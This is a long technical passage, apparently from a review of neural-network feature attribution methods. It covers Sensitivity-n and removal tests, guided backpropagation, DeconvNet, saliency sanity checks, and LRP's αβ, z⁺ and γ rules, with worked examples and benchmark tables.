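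Interactions between features can prevent any single attribution from satisfying Sensitivity-n for every n. In a product of d features that all equal 1, removing any set of them lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-n requires the attributions in every set of n to sum to 1. Attributions of 1/n do this, but they differ for each n. For products of this kind, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds up the errors over all possible removals and conjectures that even the best attribution's total error grows exponentially with d. Part of that growth comes from the number of subsets, which doubles with each added feature.

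### The 2018 experiments

Since no method can satisfy the property for every n on a typical network, Ancona and colleagues measured how nearly each one does. For a given input and a given n, the procedure was:

1. Draw 100 random sets of n features.
2. For each set, compute the sum of its attributions and the drop in the output when all its features are set to zero.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 drops.
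4. Average the correlation over about 1,000 inputs.

They repeated this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features. Sampling was unavoidable because the number of possible sets is astronomical. The networks were:

| Data | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus | 97.9% to 99.1% |
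| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A convolutional network with ReLU | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% on the 1,000 images used |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | A shallow network with one hidden layer, and an LSTM | 87.3% for both |

For colour images they summed the attributions of a pixel's three channels and removed all three together. For text they did the same with the 32 numbers that represent each word.

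Occlusion had the highest correlation for the smallest sets, but this fell steadily as n grew. The gradient-based methods were better suited to large sets, where features act together. For example, Ancona and colleagues took an image of a zero, classified by a network with sigmoid units, and removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following that of integrated gradients had the larger effect. Integrated gradients had highlighted the empty middle of the digit, where a single pixel may matter little but many together matter a lot.

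Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored almost the same on most networks, which supports using DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. On the fully connected MNIST network with tanh, gradient × input was closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods were. This suggests that the derivative with respect to each feature at the input was close to its average as that feature alone varied.

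On the shallow IMDB network, all the methods coincided, with correlations close to 1 for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues conclude that this network is almost linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. By the corrected proposition, high scores for occlusion alone would show only that the words hardly interact. Because gradient × input scored just as high, there is evidence that the words' individual effects are also close to linear.

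Two methods failed on particular networks. One was ε-LRP, which diverged from the others with sigmoid and softplus units because their ratio f(z)/z is unbounded near z = 0. On ReLU networks, ε-LRP matched gradient × input, as the theory predicts.

DeepLIFT failed on the LSTM, which multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (2, 2) its factors are 1 and 2, so the output is 2. With a zero baseline, the secant slopes of the two ReLUs are 1/2 and 1. If we keep the ordinary derivative for the product, x₁ has a modified derivative of 2 × 1/2 = 1 and x₂ has one of 1 × 1 = 1. The attributions are then (2, 2), which sum to twice the output. Integrated gradients gives (3/2, 1/2), which sum to the output.

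Inception V3 was hard for every gradient-based method. They often got the sign of a contribution wrong, and their maps were noisy.

### What the correlation leaves out

The measured score is weaker than Sensitivity-n itself, because a Pearson correlation does not change if we double every attribution or add the same constant to each one. Adding a constant shifts every sum by the same amount, since every set has n members. In the running example, Sensitivity-1 requires attributions of (2, 1). DeepLIFT gives (4/3, 2/3), exactly two thirds of those values, so it scores a perfect 1 at n = 1 although both numbers are too small.

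The experiments never tested completeness directly, because there is only one way to remove all the features, and a correlation can't be computed from a single point. A method can score well even if its attributions sum to a total far from the actual change in output.

The score also separates methods poorly on larger image classifiers. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) applied it to ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and found that every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale. A modified test raised the scores to about 30% of the scale. Occlusion with 8×8-pixel tiles then scored perfectly for small n, because its attributions are the drops in output when those tiles are removed. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that 100 random sets are a small sample when an image has thousands of pixels. It removes random sets of image segments instead, which leaves far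 fewer combinations to sample.

### Objections to scoring by removal

A more basic problem is that a network may respond to a zeroed input because the input is strange, not because information is missing. In the MNIST images used in the 2018 experiments, the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, so zero was mid-grey. Setting hundreds of pixels to zero covered the digit and background with grey specks that no training image contained.

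Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how much this matters. They set the weights of image classifiers by hand, so they knew which pixels the networks used. The networks count the pixels of certain colours. One version ignores all other colours, and another reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer and compared this ranking with those from three removal tests. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, and insertion adds them in that order to a blank image:

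| Test | Rank correlation with the true ranking, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Sensitivity-n did best in both cases but was imperfect even when nothing unusual happened. The experiment also shows that the attributions can be fragile. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed Zhang and colleagues' accuracy threshold when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was pure black.

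Another objection is that which methods score best depends on how pixels are deleted, even for a linear model, where unfamiliar inputs cause no trouble. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that if deletion sets pixels to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method based on random masks, get the best possible scores on a linear model. If deletion adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the best scores go to saliency maps and SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input. This is because zeroing a pixel changes the output by the pixel's contribution, its weight times its value, whereas the effect of added noise depends only on the output's sensitivity to the pixel, which is the weight alone.

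A removal test favours methods whose baseline matches the value it substitutes for removed features. All the methods in the 2018 comparison used a zero baseline, explicitly or implicitly, and the test also set removed features to zero. The comparison is therefore reasonable among those methods, but it can't show that zero was the right choice.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using replacements such as noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement. No existing replacement both removed information well and kept the images close to those the network was trained on.

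Researchers have tried several fixes. One, known as ROAR, retrains the network on images with the selected pixels removed. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and each attribution method then explains a different network. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. *H-Sets* (2026) cites the computation needed for retraining as a reason to use ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings.

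Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tune the network once, with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. Because the patches are random, they carry no information about the class, and the same network can be used to test every attribution method. For ResNet-50, accuracy on intact images barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch removed from each image, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, which indicates that the blank patches themselves had caused some of the original network's errors. Their score compares the ranking of patches by attribution with the ranking by drop in output when each patch is removed, so it resembles Sensitivity-1 for patches. Like Sensitivity-1, it misses effects that appear only when several patches are removed together.

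### Later rankings

The 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the networks were small even then, and later tests on larger networks rank the methods differently. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran Sensitivity-n on 1,000 ImageNet images and found relatively low scores for integrated gradients and DeepSHAP. Coarser methods such as Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late convolutional layer, did better.

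*Playing the Network Backward* provides a recent comparison on 565 ImageNet images. It uses pixel flipping, a form of deletion, and measures the area under the class score while the top 20% of pixels are replaced by the image's mean colour. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 8.08 |
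| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 5.82 | 7.93 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 9.32 | 5.29 | not tested |
| ε-LRP | 8.17 | 4.91 | 6.76 |
| LRP with the γ rule | 7.89 | 4.43 | 6.40 |

DeepLIFT clearly beats integrated gradients here, although the two were nearly interchangeable in 2018. The baseline may explain part of the gap, since integrated gradients started from a black image while the test replaced pixels with the mean colour.

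ε-LRP is not equivalent to gradient × input here, even on the two ReLU networks, because the values of ε selected on separate validation images were large: 1 for VGG-16 and 2 for ResNet-50. The comparison does not include gradient × input itself. It also ranks pixels by the absolute size of their attributions, whereas Hesse and colleagues found that signed attributions often score better than absolute ones.

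Changing the baseline can considerably raise a method's place in such a ranking. Kavak and Wachinger averaged integrated gradients over several baselines of random noise, clipped to the valid pixel range. Among 15 methods, this version came first on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. On both deletion and insertion, it beat integrated gradients with the usual black baseline and methods that use generative models to construct curved input paths.

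*MambaLIFT* (2026) adapts the reference-based approach to VMamba, an image model that is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer. It outscored MambaLRP, the corresponding version of LRP, on 1,000 images when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour. Because such results depend on the replacement, the study repeated the test with blurred pixels.

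## Rules that look at the backward signal: DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

In every method so far, the factor at a nonlinearity depends only on the unit's pre-activations. In DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, it also depends on the sign of the backward signal. Both produce much cleaner maps than the gradient does, but there is good evidence that these maps reflect the image more than the network's decision.

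*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used DeconvNet to show which patterns in an image activate a given unit. The method runs the network's layers in reverse, from the unit to the pixels. At each max-pooling layer, it sends the signal to the position that held the largest value, which the forward pass recorded in "switches". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that DeconvNet is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), combines DeconvNet's treatment of ReLU with the gradient's.

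### What happens at one ReLU

Suppose that a backward signal s reaches a ReLU with pre-activation z. The three methods pass on different amounts:

| z | s | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | s | s | s |
| Positive | Negative | s | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | s | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient passes the signal if z is positive, DeconvNet if s is positive, and guided backpropagation if both are. In the PyTorch class from the first section, editing `g` is not enough, because `g` receives only z. We have to change the last line of `backward`:

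```python
return signal.clamp(min=0)               # DeconvNet
return signal.clamp(min=0) * (z > 0)     # guided backpropagation
```

The map is the signal that arrives at the pixels, usually without multiplying by the input.

In the running example at (2, 2), every z and every signal is positive, so all three methods give (1, 1). At (2, 0), the unit h₂ is inactive, so the gradient and guided backpropagation give (1, 0). DeconvNet still gives (1, 1), even though a small change in x₂ does not affect the output.

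Blocking negative signals causes a different error, because it discards the effect of inputs that raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it. In the earlier network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU is active at (1/4, 1/4) and the gradient is (1, 1). But the signal at the ReLU is −1, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both give (0, 0).

### Why no g(z) gives these rules

Suppose two paths from the output meet at an active hidden unit, carrying signals of +3 and −2. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 1 whether we add the signals before or after passing them through the unit. In guided backpropagation the order matters, because it clips negative signals to zero. Clipping the sum gives max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, while clipping each signal before adding gives 3 + 0 = 3.

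The path sum treats each path separately, while backpropagation merges paths as it goes, so the path sum holds only if the two results are equal. Here, the path carrying −2 would contribute nothing on its own, but it reduces the total from 3 to 1 when combined with the other path. No fixed product of weights and g values can describe a path whose contribution depends on other paths.

If we run the backward pass once and record which ReLUs let the signal through, we can write the resulting map as a path sum with factors of 0 and 1. These factors depend on the chosen output and on all the weights above each unit. The same unit with the same z might pass the signal for one class and block it for another, so the factor is not a function of z.

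The backward pass is therefore no longer linear, as *When Explanations Lie* also notes, and the linearity axiom fails. Suppose the +3 comes from the score for class A and the −2 from the score for class B. The unit passes on 3 when we explain A, 0 when we explain B, and 1 when we explain A + B. It passes on 5 when we explain the difference A − B, so subtracting one class's map from the other's does not explain why the network preferred A to B.

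### Recovering the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that both methods partly reconstruct the image. Their main theorems concern a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. The convolutional layer has many filters (sets of weights that it applies to every patch of the image), and all the network's weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Because this network is untrained, its map should not reveal anything about a class.

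A filter is active on a patch if the weighted sum of the patch's pixels is positive. For a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), the active filters are those with a positive first weight. Their second weights are positive as often as negative, so the average active filter points in the direction (1, 0), which is the patch itself. This holds for any patch, and the methods differ in how they combine the filters:

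- **Guided backpropagation** adds up the active filters with factors that are never negative. The sum approximates the patch, and all the patches together approximate the image, whichever class we explain.
- **The gradient** adds up the active filters with factors of random sign. They cancel, leaving noise.
- **DeconvNet** uses factors that are never negative but includes the inactive filters. The average of all the filters is zero, so this also leaves noise.

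The average active filter has the same direction as the patch but not the same length, so dark patches are recovered as strongly as bright ones.

Max pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation. The switches send the signal only to the largest value in each window, which is usually the output of an active unit, so they approximate the condition on z that DeconvNet lacks. This fits the finding in *Striving for Simplicity* that DeconvNet fails completely without switches, while guided backpropagation works equally well with or without them. The approximation is imperfect because an active unit receives no signal when a neighbour in its window has a larger value. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps.

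The number of filters needed for recovery grows with patch size. For patches of 3×3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough for a small error. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input, so recovery needs far more units. With 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation produced only noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, the picture was worse than with 64 convolutional filters.

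The theory extends approximately to deep random networks, but the argument is looser for trained ones. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the map recovers only the image patches that contain them. Nie and colleagues argue that the map hardly depends on the class because all the units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have nearly the same modified gradient. They infer this from two units whose incoming weights have similar histograms. This evidence is weak because two units can have identical histograms even if their large weights are on different inputs.

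The experiments are more convincing. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. In both a trained and a random VGG-16, the gradient maps differed much more between classes than the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation maps did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the other two stayed almost the same, although a method that explained the decision should have produced a different map when the decision changed.

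### The model-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this concern into a general test. If we replace a network's trained weights with random ones, an explanation of what it learned should change. They randomised weights in two ways:

- **Cascading:** start at the output layer and work down, randomising more of the network at each step.
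- **Independent:** randomise one layer and keep the trained weights in all the others.

They applied the test to Inception v3 on ImageNet, in 17 stages, and to small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. At each stage, they compared the new maps with the originals using rank correlations, with and without the signs of the attributions, and two measures of image similarity. The methods fell into three groups:

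| Methods | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed substantially |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The maps hardly changed |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it has the same problem. The methods in the middle group keep the object's outline because they multiply by the input, which leaves a background of zeros blank whatever the weights are.

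Adebayo and colleagues compare guided backpropagation to an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using any model. The edge detector's output looks much like a guided backpropagation map, and a viewer may mistake it for an explanation because the object's edges seem a plausible reason for the prediction.

The original result was somewhat exaggerated. *When Explanations Lie* confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The recovery theory predicts some change in the maps, because random filters let through the whole image and trained filters only parts of it. The main finding still held after the correction, since guided backpropagation was among the seven methods that failed the paper's own test, along with DeconvNet, which Adebayo and colleagues had not tested. Some of the others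 failed for a different reason, the convergence of the z⁺ rule, which the next section covers.

### Criticism of the test

The result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both correctly give maps of the digit. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the second task it highlighted the correct photograph.

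These examples show that guided backpropagation can reveal what a network has learned to ignore. But Yona and Greenfeld compared maps from different networks, so their examples do not contradict Nie and colleagues' finding that the method is insensitive to class within a single network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods, partly because it favours noise. The main similarity measure, SSIM, contains the covariance between the two maps, which is about zero if the maps are unrelated noise. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

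Another problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the computation intact. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, changing the upper layers can't make it affect the network's output. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, also preserve information. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

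Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. Suppose every activation in one group is ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, when the first group's total contribution to a unit above is positive, the second group's total contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. So regions with strong activations will usually dominate the map both before and after randomisation.

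Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a removal test on three ImageNet classifiers. The test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class score. This may have favoured guided backpropagation, which highlights edges, because blurring removes edges and texture. Regions that matter to a classifier are also easier to find when the image has one main object, and a map need not be specific to the class to find them.

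They accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all. A method may fail this check for a legitimate reason, and the size of the change does not show which of two passing methods is better.

### Current use

Researchers still run the test, often with modifications. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposed one version that averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise, and another that avoids similarity measures. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both modified versions to Grad-CAM on three architectures. The scores were all zero or very small, and the study concluded that these measures are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

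The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result of the randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer with built-in explanations. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing changed, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is always high for smooth maps without negative values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic and cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

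*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward computations instead of the maps. Its game framework, which the next section introduces, represents a backward pass as a probability distribution over routes through the network. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no routes in common. The distance between the trained and randomised networks rose sharply as soon as the study randomised the first layer, then levelled off near the value for two entirely random networks. Yet some maps stayed similar. On a vision transformer, the maps from one form of LRP had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after full randomisation. Across images, the distance between computations was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps.

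So a map can look similar even after the computation that produced it has changed, because many different sets of routes can add up to similar totals at the pixels. This helps to locate the failure, but it is still a failure because the user sees only the map. The study measured this for gradients and LRP, so its results can't be used to defend DeconvNet or guided backpropagation.

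## Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

Guided backpropagation discards negative backward signals. The αβ, z⁺ and γ rules of LRP and the RevealCancel rule of DeepLIFT instead depend on whether each contribution wₖⱼxⱼ raised or lowered a unit's pre-activation in the forward pass. The LRP rules give clean maps of images and often do well in removal tests, but the z⁺ rule can produce almost the same map for every class.

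### The αβ, z⁺ and γ rules

Let cₖⱼ = wₖⱼxⱼ be the contribution of unit j to the pre-activation zₖ of unit k. Its positive part is c⁺ = max(c, 0), and the size of its negative part is c⁻ = max(−c, 0). The positive contributions to unit k add up to Pₖ and the negative ones to −Nₖ, so zₖ = Pₖ − Nₖ if there is no bias.

The αβ rule shares out relevance separately for the two signs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α·cₖⱼ⁺/Pₖ − β·cₖⱼ⁻/Nₖ) · Rₖ

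Here β ≥ 0 and α − β = 1, so the shares sum to 1 at any unit that has contributions of both signs. The name α2β1 means α = 2 and β = 1. The z⁺ rule is α1β0, which ignores negative contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (cₖⱼ⁺/Pₖ) · Rₖ

The γ rule keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (cₖⱼ + γ·cₖⱼ⁺) / (Σᵢ (cₖᵢ + γ·cₖᵢ⁺)) · Rₖ

With γ = 0 this is LRP's basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺ rule. For the linear model 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), which outputs 2, the rules give:

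| Rule | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 |
| α2β1 | 4 | −2 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| z⁺ | 2 | 0 |

This model has no nonlinearity, so there is nowhere to put a substitute function g, and the framework of Ancona and colleagues can only give (3, −1). The other rules change the linear step itself. When a layer's inputs are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, the backward signal under the z⁺ rule is

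sⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ⁺ · (f(zₖ)/Pₖ) · sₖ

Negative weights drop out. The factor at the nonlinearity also changes, because Pₖ is not a function of zₖ. For example, contributions of 3 and −1 give the same zₖ as a single contribution of 2, but a different Pₖ. The γ rule also changes the weights, replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺.

The detach technique from the first section still works if we apply it to a whole layer. For non-negative inputs `x`, these lines output f(z) but have the derivative that the z⁺ rule needs:

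```python
z = x @ W.T + b
p = x @ W.clamp(min=0).T                   # positive weights only
r = (f(z) / p.clamp(min=1e-9)).detach()
out = p * r + (f(z) - p * r).detach()
```

The basic rule is an αβ rule in which α = P/z and β = N/z differ for each unit. A unit with P = 10 and N = 9 turns a relevance of 1 into +10 and −9. Fixing β prevents such large values of opposite sign. In their removal tests, Binder and colleagues used a compromise that sets β from each unit's ratio of N to P, with a maximum of 3. Their printed solution for β has a sign error. The correct solution is N/(P − N), so their method is the same as the basic rule until β reaches 3.

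The best values of α and β seem to depend on the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

### The running example and deep Taylor decomposition

In the running example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 1) at (2, 2), the output unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 2 from h₁ and 1 from h₂. The z⁺ rule therefore gives h₁ two thirds of this relevance and h₂ one third. Each hidden unit has only one input and passes all its relevance to it, so the attributions are (4/3, 2/3).

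DeepLIFT gave the same result as the z⁺ rule because the only negative terms in this network are biases. With a zero baseline, each hidden unit has a baseline pre-activation equal to its bias b and a baseline output of 0. The change in z is then z − b, which equals P, the sum of the positive contributions, when no contribution is negative. The change in output is f(z), so DeepLIFT's secant slope equals the z⁺ factor f(z)/P at every unit. The two methods differ when a weight is negative. For 3x₁ − x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, DeepLIFT gives (3, −1) and the z⁺ rule gives (2, 0).

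The α2β1 rule gives attributions of (16/3, 8/3) here, which sum to 8 instead of 2. Relevance doubles in each layer because the rule doubles the positive share and no unit has a negative contribution to balance it.

Deep Taylor decomposition (Montavon et al., 2017) offers a justification for the z⁺ rule. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations below it and finds a root point, where that function is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point then gives each activation a share of the relevance equal to its weight times its distance from the root point.

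We get the z⁺ rule by shrinking all activations with positive weights by the same proportion and leaving the others unchanged. In the running example, the output unit reaches zero when its inputs (2, 1) shrink by two thirds to (2/3, 1/3). The inputs move by 4/3 and 2/3, which are their z⁺ shares. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), deep Taylor decomposition and α1β0 give identical results on ReLU networks.

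The strength of the justification depends on the choice of root. We could also bring the output to zero by reducing h₁ from 2 to 0 and leaving h₂ unchanged, and the shares would then be (2, 0).

### RevealCancel

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can hide an input whose effect cancels another's. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the minimum of two inputs, which a network can compute as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

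At (1, 3), with a zero baseline, the hidden ReLU has a pre-activation of −2 and outputs 0, as it does at the baseline. Its secant slope is therefore 0, and the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1, 0). But x₂ does affect the output, because if it were zero, the ReLU would output 1 and the minimum would be 0. The Rescale rule misses this effect because the −3 from x₂ outweighs the +1 from x₁ inside the hidden unit.

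RevealCancel gives the positive and negative contributions separate slopes. Let Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ be the sums of the positive and negative terms wᵢΔxᵢ. The rule measures the effect of Δz⁺ on the unit's output without Δz⁻ and with it, and takes the average:

Δf⁺ = ½·[f(z̄ + Δz⁺) − f(z̄)] + ½·[f(z̄ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z̄ + Δz⁻)]

Exchanging Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ in the formula for Δf⁺ gives Δf⁻. The values Δf⁺ and Δf⁻ are the Shapley values of the positive and negative groups. The multipliers are Δf⁺/Δz⁺ for positive contributions and Δf⁻/Δz⁻ for negative ones.

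At (1, 3), Δz⁺ is 1 and Δz⁻ is −3:

- Δf⁺ = ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(0 − 0) = ½
- Δf⁻ = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(0 − 1) = −½

The output subtracts the hidden unit, so x₁ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ gets ½. The Shapley–Shubik method gave the same equal split earlier. The multiplier depends on the sign of the contribution as well as on z, so no single g(z) expresses it. In the running example every change is positive, and RevealCancel gives the same result as the Rescale rule.

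The two slopes can also assign undeserved credit. For example, the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs 0 both at the input (2, 2) and at the baseline, and Rescale gives (0, 0). RevealCancel gives (½, −½), because x₁ alone would have activated the unit. This credit is noise if the unit's role is to detect a pattern that the input doesn't contain.

Shrikumar and colleagues found evidence of both effects in a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 20% of the image's pixels, choosing those that most favoured the original digit over the target. RevealCancel changed the classifier's relative score for the two digits more than the other backward methods did, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse.

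The results on simulated DNA were more mixed. A network had to recognise sequences that contained both of two motifs, a task that resembles taking a minimum. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear copy of one motif a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers too added noise. The best combination was Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

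### Why the z⁺ rule can lose the class

*When Explanations Lie* explains why maps from the z⁺ rule hardly depend on a network's last layer. For a fixed image, the rule multiplies the relevance by one matrix per layer. The entries of each matrix are the shares cₖⱼ⁺/Pₖ, so they are never negative, and each column sums to 1.

Multiplying by such a matrix averages its columns. Suppose that every layer has two units and the shares are

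- 0.7 and 0.3 from the first upper unit
- 0.4 and 0.6 from the second

If we explain class A, all the relevance starts at the first unit, and if we explain class B, it starts at the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B | Difference in the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
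| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, and both vectors approach (0.571, 0.429). The product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The map at the bottom then has the same pattern whatever relevance we feed in at the top, and the class can change only the map's scale or sign. The pattern still depends on the image and on the lower layers.

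Negative shares can prevent this. If the shares were (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), where each pair also sums to 1, each layer would double the difference between the classes.

The theorem in *When Explanations Lie* covers infinite products of non-negative matrices that approach a limit. It excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two orthogonal columns, meaning columns that share no lower unit. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, distant units have no inputs in common, so convergence across the image is slower. Filters of size 1×1 never overlap, so convergence happens only within each location. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone does not establish how closely they approach the limit.

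### Which methods converged

The experiments in *When Explanations Lie* used a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images for each. To measure convergence directly, the paper replaced the relevance in a late layer with each of two random vectors and propagated both downward. A cosine similarity of 1 between the results means that the lower map has lost all information about the late-layer vector except its scale and sign.

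| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule, DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| z⁺ rule | Fast convergence, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even on the small network |
| α2β1 | Convergence |
| α5β4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution (which use signal patterns estimated from data) | Convergence |

The theorem does not apply to α2β1, which has negative shares, but in practice these shares were not enough to prevent convergence. Large enough values of α and β prevented it but produced noisy maps.

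A simpler test compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class. The similarity was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. This is stronger evidence than the randomisation test because the network stays intact and only the class being explained changes.

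DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its linear step keeps the signs of the weights. Its implementation tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other, so the two keep mixing. In the study, DeepLIFT converged as well without this mixing. The basic LRP rule avoids convergence for a similar reason, since it equals gradient × input on ReLU networks.

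*When Explanations Lie* suggests that few people noticed this problem because most test images contain a single object, so a map of the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. Users can also blame a strange map on the network instead of the attribution method. The problem may hardly matter for some tasks. For example, a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans may rely on local features that all indicate the same diagnosis.

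### Mixed rules and other replies

LRP's developers rarely recommend one rule for the whole network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes different rules as suitable for different layers, and *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* gives a "best practice" of using the basic rule in fully connected layers and the αβ rule in convolutional ones. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε-rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and, at the input, a special rule for bounded values such as pixels. Binder and colleagues reduced γ exponentially from 1 to 0.01 across convolutional layers of VGG-16.

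Keeping signed shares near the output should preserve class information, since convergence is fastest in the fully connected layers. *When Explanations Lie* tested this and found only a partial improvement. On VGG-16, the upper layers could now strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but the details within each region stayed the same. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and below it the same relevance pattern enters at every location, so its maps still converged across the image.

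Another remedy is to subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. *EVO-LRP* (2025) mentions this as a workaround for LRP variants that ignore the class. But if the two maps are nearly identical, the difference between them is tiny and lacks the same detail.

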